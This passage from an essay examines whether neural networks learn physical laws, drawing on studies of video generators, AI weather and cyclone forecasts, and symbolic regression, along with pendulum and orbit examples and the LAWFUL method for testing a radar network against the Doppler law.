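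"How Far Is Video Generation from World Model: A Physical Law Perspective" also tests which features determine the training example a model treats as closest. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. Tests of other pairs of features ranked their influence, from strongest to weakest, as colour, size, velocity, shape. Because colour ranks above velocity, a slow ball whose colour belonged only to fast balls in training tends to speed up. Colour predicted speed perfectly in that training set, so the data fit a rule based on colour as well as they fit inertia. But a model that had learned inertia would have kept the ball at its initial speed.

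The models did much better on new combinations of objects. In a more complicated simulator, each video contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which allows 70 sets. The researchers held back ten sets for testing and had people judge whether the generated videos were physically plausible. When the training data covered 6 sets, the judges found 67 per cent of the videos implausible. With 60 sets and ten times as many training videos, the figure fell to 10 per cent. Human judgement is a looser test than measuring speed error, since a video can look plausible and still be wrong.

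Commercial video generators have improved a great deal since then. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 can generate clips of a basketball bouncing down stairs that are consistent with gravity and conservation of momentum. But people often film bouncing balls, so the training data may include similar scenes, and outsiders cannot check because the models are closed. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) adds that an apple may fall in a generated video only because the text prompt called for it.

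*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites a newer evaluation, by Huberman and colleagues, alongside Kang's as evidence that larger video diffusion models still fail to extrapolate basic mechanics, although their internal states contain a readable signal of whether a motion is plausible. In *MPMWorlds*, Kovačič and Ellis (2026) had two kinds of model continue simulated videos of fluids and soft objects. A video diffusion model was better at picking up the objects' geometry, but its continuations became physically implausible. A model that writes simulator code struggled to infer the physical parameters, but its continuations stayed stable. The second model had an advantage because its code used a simulation method that people had already worked out.

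### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models take the current state of the whole atmosphere and predict its state some hours later. Forecasters repeat this step to look further ahead. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They are often compared with HRES, the high-resolution forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere.

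Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with the neural weather models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on record-breaking events. They counted a 2020 temperature as a heat record if it was higher than any in the 1979 to 2017 data for the same grid cell and calendar month. They defined cold and wind records in the same way. On land, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

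Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate than all three networks at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old maximum. HRES's errors grew much less with that margin. The results for 2018 were similar.

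Zhang and colleagues attribute the cap to a failure to extrapolate, but that cannot be the whole reason. The records in their study are monthly, so an April record can be cooler than ordinary July afternoons in the same place, which the training data included. One version of GraphCast also had extra training on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, and HRES still beat it on the records.

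Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point to another cause. These networks output a single forecast and were trained to minimise its squared error, so the best forecast by that measure is the average of what might happen. If a town has an even chance of 34 °C or 40 °C, the average is 37 °C, and a network that outputs 37 °C will miss a 40 °C record even if it has learned the odds exactly. HRES computes one possible course of the weather, so it may reach 40 °C. Scoring only the days when a record occurred therefore favours HRES. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this selection problem and repeated the comparison on events that both GraphCast and HRES had forecast as records. HRES was again more accurate, but GraphCast was still forecasting an average.

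Wessel and colleagues compared three systems that each produce many possible forecasts: Google's GenCast and WeatherNext 2, and the European Centre's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. They scored the probabilities each system gave to record heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than the physics ensemble and GenCast 21 per cent better. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast.

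The physics ensemble includes the equations of atmospheric motion but still performed worse than the two networks on unprecedented cases, so poor performance on such cases is weak evidence that a system lacks the law. One problem was that the ensemble's forecasts clustered too closely together. A simple statistical correction reduced its misses to between 9 and 16 per cent, but its probabilities were still worse than those of the networks.

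These results depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues first used the European Centre's own estimate of the weather at each moment, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When checked against ERA5, the physics ensemble gave better probabilities for records 72 hours ahead, and the networks gave better ones 84 hours ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the networks did better at both lead times, by 7 to 10 per cent at 72 hours and 16 to 19 per cent at 84. Wessel and colleagues add that their study, which covers one variable in one year, does not rule out limits to extrapolation.

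### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Removing events from the training data is a more direct way to test extrapolation. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with a network called FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They deleted every training sample in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed about a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed a quarter of the samples at random but kept the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different starting weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

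The versions of the network whose training data included strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though they underestimated their strength. In forecasts from the version trained without them, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, this version weakened the storm towards the range in that data. It scored as well as the other versions on ordinary weather, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

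Two further versions of the network were trained without strong cyclones from one ocean, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both did much better on that ocean's storms than the version trained without any strong cyclones. For 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong cyclones from that ocean did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressures are just as low, because a different process drives them and their winds relate to pressure differently. A single variable such as pressure is therefore a poor guide to whether a storm is new to the network.

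Sun and colleagues also checked a physical relation directly. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds in a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy gradient-wind balance:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the speed of the wind around it, and $f$ a number that represents the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of the curved path and the rotation. Neither the version trained on the full data nor the version trained without strong cyclones reproduced this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, yet the full-data version forecast strong cyclones much better. Its better forecasts therefore do not show that it had learned the relation. Sun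 and colleagues attribute the other version's failure mainly to the absence of comparable storms from its training data.

In a May 2026 talk summarising comparisons with physics-based forecasts, Zhang and colleagues reported that AI models predict a cyclone's track more accurately than HRES but make larger errors in its intensity than operational physics-based forecasts. That fits Sun's results, since track depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare even when the storm itself is rare.

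### Missing data, missing law and built-in form

The training data for the version of FourCastNet without strong cyclones did include weaker ones, and the same equations govern both. A network that had learned those equations in a general form would have forecast the strong cyclones, so its failure is evidence that it had not. It could still have learned some of the physics of weak cyclones, and such networks do respond sensibly to some imposed disturbances. The network fitted to $1/r^2$ can be arbitrarily accurate between 0.5 and 2, and it is fair to say that it has learned the law in that range, since Newton's law itself has a limited domain of validity. Sometimes the input lacks the information needed for a correct prediction. Kang and colleagues found that when a ball and a gap differ in width by about a pixel, it is impossible to tell from the image whether the ball will fit, and the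 generated video can be plausible but wrong.

Success outside the training range needs the same scrutiny, because the architecture may have supplied the law's form. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) trained a network on sums of up to 16 digits, and it then added million-digit numbers without error. Networks trained on short sums often fail on longer ones. Wei's architecture makes each position's update depend only on its neighbours and applies the same rule at every position, so the network had to learn only that rule from data. It repeats the rule until the digits stop changing, which lets a carry travel as far as necessary. A million-digit sum is hardly a new case for such a rule, because the small groups of neighbouring digits in it also occur in short sums.

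Wei argues that for an exact rule such as addition, any accuracy below 100 per cent proves that a network has not learned the rule, since a child who understands addition does not occasionally get 5 for 2 + 2. But an adult who adds 16-digit numbers by hand sometimes makes mistakes, and in continuous physics even a solver that uses the right law gives approximate answers.

For gravity, researchers could measure how much the architecture contributes by training the same network on false laws. If the pull weakens with the cube of the distance, the network that works with logarithms will learn a line with slope −3 instead of −2, so it takes the exponent from the data. If the pull weakens exponentially, the network can fit it inside the training range but will make wrong predictions outside it, because a straight line in logarithms can represent only a power of the distance.

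## Laws that hold only within a range

Newton's law of gravitation is slightly wrong. It predicts that a lone planet traces the same ellipse forever, so its closest point to the sun, the perihelion, stays fixed. Mercury's perihelion moves, mostly because the other planets pull on it, but in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced an unexplained remainder. *Was Einstein Right?* (2014) gives its modern value as 42.98 arcseconds per century, about a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers looked for an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit and found none. Einstein's general relativity, which replaces the force of gravity with curved space and time, accounts for the remainder while keeping the predictions for the other planets accurate.

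To see how small the error is, add a correction to Newton's law, as Wells (2011), in *When effective theories predict*, does:

$$\text{force} = \frac{GMm}{r^2}\left(1 + \frac{2R}{r}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the planet's mass and $R$ is an unknown length. The ellipse now turns by a small angle on each lap, and $R$ must be 4.4 kilometres to match the part of Mercury's precession that Newton's law leaves unexplained. Mercury is about 58 million kilometres from the sun, so the correction adds less than two ten-millionths to the pull. Astronomers noticed it only because the turning builds up over some 415 laps per century. A network whose predictions of planetary motion perfectly matched Newton's law would have learned a false law, but it would be odd to say it had learned no physics.

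### Effective theories

In physics, an effective theory is one that captures the relevant physics within a limited range of distances, speeds or energies. A law's domain of validity is the range in which it holds to a stated accuracy. Outside that range another theory is needed, such as general relativity close to a very massive body.

Such theories work because fine detail usually has little effect at a distance. Suppose the sun were really two equal halves, each a distance $a$ from the centre, on the line towards the planet. The pull per unit of the planet's mass would be

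$$\frac{GM}{2}\left[\frac{1}{(r-a)^2} + \frac{1}{(r+a)^2}\right] = \frac{GM}{r^2}\left(1 + \frac{3a^2}{r^2} + \dots\right)$$

At a distance of $10a$, the separation between the two halves adds 3 per cent to the pull. At $1000a$ it adds three parts in a million, and only the sun's total mass matters in practice. Castellani (2000) explains in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* that particle physics works similarly. If a heavy particle takes an energy $\Lambda$ to create, its effects on collisions at a much lower energy $E$ shrink as a power of $E/\Lambda$. Physicists can leave the particle out until $E$ approaches $\Lambda$, and then they need a new theory.

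A fair test of a network covers only laws whose effects are detectable in its training data. Mercury's positions over a few orbits, recorded to four digits, don't show the effects of general relativity, so no network could learn it from them.

Some laws carry a warning about their own limits. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, writes gravity as Newton's law multiplied by a series:

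$$1 + a_1\frac{r_0}{r} + a_2\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^2 + \dots$$

The length $r_0$ is about 3 kilometres for the sun. Far away, each term is much smaller than the one before. Near $r_0$ they all matter, and the formula is no longer predictive. Rivat calls this an intrinsic limit, because one can estimate it before making any measurements near $r_0$. Newton's original law has only extrinsic limits, which show up when a measurement disagrees with it. Newton thought the law was exact, but Wells argues that Newton's successors should have expected corrections, because extra terms like these respect every symmetry of Newtonian physics and nothing else rules them out.

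That argument implies that a correction exists but doesn't identify it. Wells also considers a correction to the force that falls off as $1/r^4$ instead of $1/r^3$. It fits Mercury just as well once its constant is adjusted, so a second planet is needed to distinguish the two. For the Earth, the $1/r^3$ version predicts a remainder of 3.8 arcseconds per century, while his formula for the $1/r^4$ version gives about 1.4. The measured value he quotes is 5.0 ± 1.2.

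Most of the philosophical debate about effective theories concerns what exists and whether one theory reduces to another, according to *Bottoms Up* (2022). Some philosophers conclude from the success of effective theories that physics is an endless tower of them, with no final theory. Castellani replies that their success is compatible with there being a final theory or not. Either way, Newton's law of gravity is not final, and if only exact, universal laws counted, Newton would not have known a law of gravity.

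A more useful part of the debate is about how much of an effective theory to believe. *Effective and selective realisms* describes confining a theory's troublesome features to energies far outside its domain and believing the rest. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) adds that what one believes in should also not depend on the mathematical method used. The nearest equivalent for a network would be a feature that reappears when researchers retrain it from different starting weights. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, applies a similar restriction to words, so that a term refers successfully if one can specify what it refers to within the range where the theory is accurate. On that view, "gravitational force" can refer to something real near the Earth, although general relativity contains no such force. In his earlier paper, Rivat went further and suggested treating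 approximate truth itself as relative to a scale.

### Learned to what accuracy, and where?

Claims about networks can be limited in the same way. One can ask whether a network has learned law $L$ on domain $D$ to tolerance $e$, meaning that for every case in $D$, the network's output differs from what $L$ implies by no more than $e$. The claim must also specify the output, since a network may predict the next position to within 1 per cent but get the period badly wrong. *On the reduction of general relativity to Newtonian gravitation* raises a similar worry about theories. Showing that particular relativistic formulas approach Newtonian ones in some limit does not show how arbitrary observable quantities approach their Newtonian counterparts.

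The "every case" condition is demanding, but an average over $D$ could hide large errors in rare cases, as it did with the strong cyclones in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

The tolerance also determines which laws a result can distinguish. If a network is within $e$ of two laws everywhere in $D$, the laws differ by at most $2e$ there. So $e$ must be less than half the largest gap between two laws in $D$ to show that a network follows one and not the other.

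### The pendulum

When a pendulum hangs at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back with a force proportional to $\sin\theta$. For small angles measured in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees), $\sin\theta$ is nearly equal to $\theta$, so textbooks replace the sine with the angle. This small-angle rule is itself a law, and it implies that the time for a full swing does not depend on the swing's width.

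Suppose a network trains only on pendulum swings of up to 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. At 0.2 radians, the small-angle rule overstates the force by 0.7 per cent compared with the exact sine law, and the true period is 0.25 per cent longer than the rule implies. A network accurate to 1 per cent has therefore learned both laws on that range, and its predictions there cannot show which one it "really" learned. Telling the laws apart requires an error in the force below about a third of a per cent. Running the pendulum for longer also helps, because a 0.25 per cent error in the period puts the prediction half a swing out after 200 swings.

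At 2 radians, a pendulum's true period is about 33 per cent longer than the small-angle rule gives, and the rule's force is more than twice the real one. But testing the network there may not reveal which law it learned from training on angles below 0.2 radians. A network of rectified linear units that fitted the sine perfectly in training would continue in a nearly straight line beyond that range. At 2 radians its force would be 1.96, where the small-angle rule gives 2 and the sine gives 0.91 (in units where the force is $\sin\theta$). It would appear to have learned the small-angle rule, even though it had learned the sine up to 0.2 radians.

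The formula $\theta - \theta^3/6$ is a closer approximation to $\sin\theta$. It differs by about one part in 75,000 at 0.2 radians, but at 2 radians the force it gives is 27 per cent too weak.

### When the training range and the law's domain differ

How to interpret a failed test outside the training range depends on where the law itself fails. The small-angle rule is accurate to within 1 per cent up to about 0.24 radians. The table describes a hypothetical network that does well in training and then has to predict the force on a real pendulum at a new angle.

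| Training range and the rule's domain | Trained on | Tested at | If the prediction is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They coincide | 0 to 0.24 | 1 | It has learned more than the small-angle rule | It may still have learned the rule, which is wrong here too |
| Training range lies inside the domain | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 | It may have learned the rule on a wider range than its data | It has not learned the rule beyond its data |
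| Training range extends past the domain | 0 to 2 | 2.5 | It may have learned the sine | It has learned the sine at most up to 2 |
| They partly overlap | 0.15 to 1 | 0.05 | Its predictions approach the rule at small angles, as the sine does | It fails where even the crude rule works |

When the two ranges coincide, a researcher testing whether the network follows the rule should compare the network's answer with both the rule's prediction and the pendulum's behavior. Agreement with the rule at 1 radian would mean either that the network had applied the rule outside the range where it holds, or that its architecture happens to extrapolate in a straight line.

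A law coded into a simulation holds throughout the simulation, so a network's failure outside its training range always counts against the claim that it learned the law there. Success there widens the range over which one can make that claim. For example, a network that Chen and colleagues tested followed the Doppler law at speeds outside its training data. With real data, a researcher may not know where the law stops holding.

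### Balls dropped from a bridge

de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, showed how this can go wrong with real measurements. In 2013 a group dropped 11 balls, twice each, from about 35 metres up on a bridge in Vancouver, and filmed them with a hand-held iPad at 15 frames a second. The balls included a golf ball, basketballs and whiffle balls, which are plastic balls full of holes. De Silva and colleagues discarded the bowling ball, whose data were corrupt, and fitted an equation for the acceleration of each of the others.

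Their method, SINDy, uses no neural network. It starts with a list of candidate terms, here products of the ball's height and velocity up to the third power, fits a weight for each and repeatedly deletes the terms with small weights. When SINDy treated each ball separately, most of the equations contained a force that depended on height, which does not exist. De Silva and colleagues then required all the balls to share the same terms. The height term vanished, leaving a constant and a term for air drag. For the first drop of the tennis ball, with velocity $v$ negative on the way down, they obtained

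$$\text{acceleration} = -9.08 - 0.13\,v$$

Every equation had this reasonable form, but many of the constants were inaccurate. The gravity constant, which should be 9.8 for every ball, ranged from 6.7 for a basketball to 9.8 for a whiffle ball. For several balls the drag term had the wrong sign, which would mean the air sped them up. The form of the drag term was also doubtful, because drag should grow roughly with the square of the velocity at most of the speeds in the data.

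This hardly mattered within the range of the data, but it matters a lot outside it. De Silva and colleagues fitted each equation to one drop and used it to predict the ball's height 2.8 seconds into the other. Adding the drag term to a constant acceleration greatly reduced the error, and adding a squared term brought no clear improvement. However, the tennis ball's equation implies that it would stop accelerating at about 70 metres per second, whereas the textbook formula, with a typical drag coefficient of 0.5, gives about 23. When the researchers ran several fitted models out to 15 seconds, the forecasts diverged after six or seven seconds, and the most complicated model's forecast for the golf ball went to minus infinity. *Symbolic Physics Learner* (2022) tested extrapolation on the same drops by fitting formulas to the first two seconds and scoring them on the rest. Its method gave the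 best predictions for 9 of the 11 balls.

De Silva and colleagues wrote that machine learning would draw "an Aristotelian theory of gravitation" from data on falling balls, with speed depending on mass. Their own results don't fully fit that description. None of the fitted equations contains mass, and although denser balls tended to land sooner, the basketballs fell about as fast as the densest ball. The label is still partly apt, because a heavy ball does fall through air faster than a light one of the same size. "Heavier balls fall faster" is therefore a rough law for balls dropped through air.

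The equations with drag lack breadth. Daily Philosophy's *More Aristotle than Galileo?* observes that laws fitted to everything people throw off towers would be local, failing on the moon, where there is no air. Constant acceleration fits the bridge data worse than the equations with drag, but it holds on the moon, and on Earth one can add drag as a separate influence. Interference of this kind led Cartwright to call laws false as stated. Galileo arrived at constant acceleration partly by rolling balls down ramps, which reduced the interference. An algorithm that receives only the bridge data cannot run such experiments. It can give up a little accuracy for a wider domain only if its inductive bias favours the simpler law.

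### A formula that outlasted its network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, found the same trade-off with a neural network. They trained it on a simulation of the universe containing 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter, to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. The network computes a "message" from each neighbouring halo, adds the messages up and uses the total to make its prediction. A training penalty pushed it to use as few numbers per message as possible, and it ended up using one.

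Cranmer and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the parts of the network separately. With constants $C_1$ to $C_7$, the predicted excess density $\hat\delta_i$ of halo $i$ is

$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\,|\mathbf r_i - \mathbf r_j|)^{C_7}}$$

where $M$ is a halo's mass and $|\mathbf r_i - \mathbf r_j|$ the distance between two halos. Heavy neighbours count for more and distant ones for less. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

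To test extrapolation, they removed the densest 20 per cent of cases, those with an excess above 1, and repeated the whole procedure. Symbolic regression produced a formula of the same form, and they fitted its constants to the remaining cases only.

| | Average error on training cases | Average error on removed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula from the network | 0.081 | 0.089 |

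The network was more accurate than the formula on the cases it trained on, but its error more than doubled on denser cases, while the formula's rose by a tenth. Presumably the network had fitted something close to the formula plus many small adjustments that helped only within its training data. The formula holds over a wider domain than the network, at a slightly looser tolerance. This is one problem in one simulated universe, and nobody knows the exact law for halo density, so the result does not show that the formula is that law. The formula is better understood as an effective description of gravity's effect on dark matter over billions of years.

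### Does any curve-fitter qualify?

A graded standard can seem too generous, because even a table of forces at closely spaced angles satisfies "learned the pendulum law up to 0.2 radians to within 1 per cent". Anyone whose network fails a test could also keep the claim by shrinking $D$ to the cases where the network did well, or by loosening $e$.

Researchers can block the rescue by fixing $D$ and $e$ before they test, and by making $D$ wider than the training data. But the problem of the table has no complete answer on a narrow range. Between 0 and 0.2 radians, a table with two entries and a straight line between them matches the small-angle rule to within a fraction of a per cent, so fitting a curve there is no different from learning a law.

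A curve made of straight lines needs about a dozen segments to stay within 1 per cent of $\sin\theta$ from 0 to $\pi$, and more over a wider range, whereas the sine formula needs one constant however far the pendulum swings. So the first condition to add is compactness, meaning that a short description of what the network computes must cover all of $D$ and must not lengthen as $D$ expands. Symbolic regression can search for such a description. Cranmer and colleagues chose the candidate formula with the largest proportional drop in error per unit of added complexity. Their result also shows that a network can fail this condition while containing most of what is needed to meet it. Researchers should fix the list of permitted operations in advance, since it affects how short a description can be.

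The tennis ball's equation has only two constants and still gives the wrong final speed, so compactness isn't enough. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) compared three methods that all produce short equations. Outside the training range, their normalised errors were 0.341 for SINDy, 0.162 for the symbolic regression program PySR, and 0.063 for a method that allows only equations with consistent units and the right symmetries. An equation's form matters as well as its length, and here people supplied much of the form.

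The second condition is that somebody knows the range in which the law holds. As in effective theories, it can be estimated from data inside the range by measuring the first correction to the law. Suppose a network trained on pendulum angles below 0.2 radians is accurate to one part in ten thousand. A formula fitted to its outputs will show that the force falls short of the small-angle rule by a fraction close to $\theta^2/6$. That fraction reaches 10 per cent at about 0.77 radians, where the real shortfall is 9.7 per cent. So data that stop at 0.2 radians can indicate roughly where the small-angle rule will fail, provided they are precise enough.

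It would be too strict to require the network itself to identify the range in which its law holds, since Newton did not know the range of his own law. Anyone who claims that a network has learned a law should have to state the range. A stronger claim is justified if the network also signals when it is leaving that range. One common signal is disagreement among networks trained from different starting weights, but it shows where the training data end rather than where the law fails. Ten networks trained on angles up to 0.2 radians may disagree at 1 radian, where the sine law is just as accurate. They may also agree there and all be wrong, if each extrapolates along nearly the same straight line.

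## Responses to interventions and counterfactual cases

A network can match every case in its data and still give the wrong answer when someone changes a single quantity, because quantities in observed data often vary together. For example, planets on circular orbits around a sun with $GM = 1$ always move at speed $1/\sqrt r$, where $r$ is their distance from the sun. If they all orbit in the same direction, a network trained only on these orbits could predict their motion from position alone without losing accuracy. It would fail if something pushed a planet to a different speed.

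Under Woodward's idea of invariance, a relation should survive deliberate changes to the quantities it relates, so one test is whether a network still predicts correctly after such changes. In a simulation, researchers can easily find the correct answer by restoring the state, changing one number and running the solver again. They can't rerun a real system such as the weather, so the correct answer has to come from theory, an experiment or a trusted physics-based program, each of which has its own errors.

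### The kicked planet

Suppose a planet is on the circular orbit with $r = 1$ and speed 1, and a kick along its direction of travel raises its speed to 1.2. Newton's law determines the new orbit. Because the planet now moves too fast for a circle, the point of the kick becomes its closest point to the sun, and

$$a = \frac{1}{2/r - v^2} = \frac{1}{2 - 1.44} = 1.79, \qquad e = 1 - \frac{1}{a} = 0.44, \qquad r_{\max} = a(1+e) = 2.57$$

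where $a$ is the semi-major axis, $e$ the eccentricity and $r_{\max}$ the farthest distance. A lap now takes 15.0 time units instead of 6.28.

If a planet in a circular orbit receives a kick, a model that extends the past curve still predicts that the planet will stay on the circle fitted to its earlier positions. That prediction would have been exactly right without the kick.

A subtler model might use a rule for getting each position from the two before it. On the old orbit, with positions recorded every 0.2 time units, the following rule is exact:

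$$\mathbf r_{n+1} = 2\cos(0.2)\,\mathbf r_n - \mathbf r_{n-1}$$

A rule in which the sun's pull grows in proportion to distance, as it does for a body on a spring, can match gravity on a circular orbit because the distance there never changes. If a kick knocks the body off the circle, the rule predicts an ellipse with the sun at its centre, when the sun should be at one focus.

| Rule | Position 1 time unit after the kick | Farthest distance | Time per lap |
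|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | (0.58, 1.04) | 2.57 | 15.0 |
| Spring | (0.54, 1.01) | 1.20 | 6.28 |
| Old circle | (0.54, 0.84) | 1.00 | 6.28 |

The spring rule's response to the kick is nearly right for the first few steps, so a researcher who checked only those steps might conclude that the model had learned the law of gravity. But when the real planet reaches its farthest point, half an orbit after the kick, the spring rule's prediction is more than 3 units away from it.

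Training on many different ellipses would eliminate the spring rule but would not stop a network from extending the past curve. The kicked orbit is within the ranges that Liu and colleagues used, as is any orbit that results from a kick to a speed of up to 1.22. But none of their records contains a kick. In every record, an ellipse fitted to the early positions predicts the later ones, so training rewards a network for fitting one. Many steps after a kick, a network that receives a hundred past positions would still have mostly old-orbit positions in its input. A network that receives two positions has only the new orbit to work from once both positions come from it. Under Newton's law, the future depends only on the present state, so another test, which needs no kick, is to give a network two different histories that end in the same state and check that its predictions agree.

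### Changing the state, a parameter or the law

The kick changes only the planet's state, so training data from other orbits can help the network predict the result if they include similar states. Making the sun heavier changes a parameter, and Liu and colleagues' data cannot help predict the effect because $GM$ was always 1. Data with many different suns can, provided that the sun's mass does not always vary together with something else, such as the planet's distance.

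How often each parameter value occurs in training also matters. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids in which occupied squares form a connected path from bottom to top. The parameter, the chance that a square is occupied, ranged from 0.35 to 0.6 in training. They calculated how the network's error responded to small shifts in this parameter, and predicted from this that the network would learn most about connected paths from sparse grids. They then retrained it on two sets of grids that covered the same range of parameter values. It learned to make connected paths faster from the set with more sparse grids and more slowly from the set with more dense grids.

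Some counterfactual cases change the law itself. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, a physicist could write the new equation and solve it. A trained orbit network has no input for the exponent, and data from a universe with one exponent do not show how objects would move under another. A researcher could train a network on simulated universes with several exponents, but the exponent would then be one more parameter for the network to infer from each record. So a network's failure to predict motion under a different law is not evidence that it hasn't learned the actual one.

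### LAWFUL and the Doppler law

Kicking a planet is simple because the network's inputs are positions and its outputs are positions too. Chen and colleagues designed LAWFUL for networks whose inputs and outputs do not match the quantities in the law. Their example is a transformer with 3.2 million weights that converts motion-capture recordings into radar readings. Its input is the positions of 53 reflective markers on a walking person over 256 video frames, and its output is the radar power returned at each frequency. The relevant law is the Doppler law,

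$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

where $f$ is the frequency shift, $v$ the speed towards or away from the radar, and $\lambda$ the radar's wavelength. Neither $f$ nor $v$ appears in the training data.

Chen and colleagues compare the network with the law using translations they call bridges. The input bridge calculates each marker's distance from the radar, then uses the change in distance between frames to calculate the marker's velocity towards or away from the radar. The output bridge reduces the network's predicted spectrum to its average frequency, weighted by power. A matching bridge for the law averages the markers' Doppler frequencies, weighting each by how much of the body's surface the marker represents.

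Chen and colleagues also multiply every marker's velocity along the line to the radar by a factor $\alpha$. They leave the markers' sideways motion unchanged and rebuild the track frame by frame so that the positions agree with the new velocities. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the person approaches at 30 per cent of the recorded speed, and with a negative $\alpha$, the person moves away instead.

For each $\alpha$ they measure how much the network's output scales. If $z_i$ is its average frequency for recording window $i$, and $z_i^{(\alpha)}$ is the average frequency after the change, the slope is

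$$m_f(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_i z_i\, z_i^{(\alpha)}}{\sum_i z_i^2}$$

The same calculation with the law's outputs gives $m_g(\alpha)$, which should be close to $\alpha$, since doubling the speed doubles the shift. The consistency score is

$$M = 1 - \frac{\sum_\alpha \left(m_f(\alpha) - m_g(\alpha)\right)^2}{\sum_\alpha \left(m_g(\alpha) - \bar m_g\right)^2}$$

where $\bar m_g$ is the average of the law's slopes. A perfect response scores 1. A network whose output never changed would have a slope of 1 for every $\alpha$, and over the range that Chen and colleagues used it would score about −2.2.

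The network, trained on walks in fixed directions, scored 0.988 on recordings of random walks. Because the score compares the network's new output with its old output, a constant scaling error cancels. A network that made every frequency 20 per cent too high would still score 1. The score tests whether frequency is proportional to speed, but ordinary accuracy tests have to check the constant $2/\lambda$.

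Chen and colleagues limited the factor $\alpha$ to between −1.16 and 1.16. The bound is the ratio of the highest speed the radar can resolve, 2.6 metres per second, to the highest in the training data, 2.24. They call this range the domain of validity, but the limit comes from the radar, since the Doppler law holds at far higher speeds. The good score therefore covers speeds at most 16 per cent above the fastest in training. When they tried factors out to ±2, the network departed from the law, and they could not tell whether the cause was the radar's limit, the lack of training data at those speeds, or both.

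As a control, they removed all motion towards or away from the radar and scaled only the sideways motion, which produces almost no Doppler shift. The network's output changed little, as the law requires. The control was needed because a network that associated any fast movement with high frequencies could have passed the first test.

To find which parts of the network produce the response, Chen and colleagues divided it into 18 components. They ran the network on an original recording but replaced the activations of some components with those from the altered recording. Replacing the activations of nine components recovered 91 per cent of the score. When they replaced those of the other nine instead, the score fell to about −2.5, no better than for a network that ignored the change. Nine components are half the network, but a subset of just three components recovered about half the score.

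Seven of the nine components belong to the part of the network that compares frames across time. Before that part, a linear probe could recover almost none of the markers' velocities ($R^2 = 0.019$). Within it, attention heads mix information from different frames. Probing any single head gave an $R^2$ of at most 0.213, but probing the circuit's heads together gave 0.761. Copying over only the weights with which the heads mix frames restored much more of the score than copying over only the content they mix. One head gives the most weight to the earliest frames, and another to the latest. Chen and colleagues infer that the network obtains velocity by comparing positions at different times, with gaps suited to the speed.

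The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested one linear law in one small network, and the method requires someone to supply the law in advance. Every change sped up or slowed down the whole body uniformly, so they did not test new kinds of movement or changes to a single limb. The average frequency also omits the finer structure of the spectrum, which other components might handle.

### Disturbing a weather model

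Researchers can push a weather model much as they can kick a planet. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from a seasonal average of the atmosphere, $\bar{\mathbf x}$, which the network $N$ would normally change at the first step. To hold it still, they subtracted that change every time:

$$\mathbf x(t+1) = N(\mathbf x(t)) - \left[N(\bar{\mathbf x}) - \bar{\mathbf x}\right] + \mathbf f$$

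Without a disturbance, the state stays at $\bar{\mathbf x}$ forever, so anything that happens after a local disturbance is a response to it. The researchers expected the whole globe to respond at once, because nothing in training prevents that, but in all four experiments the effects spread outwards from the disturbance.

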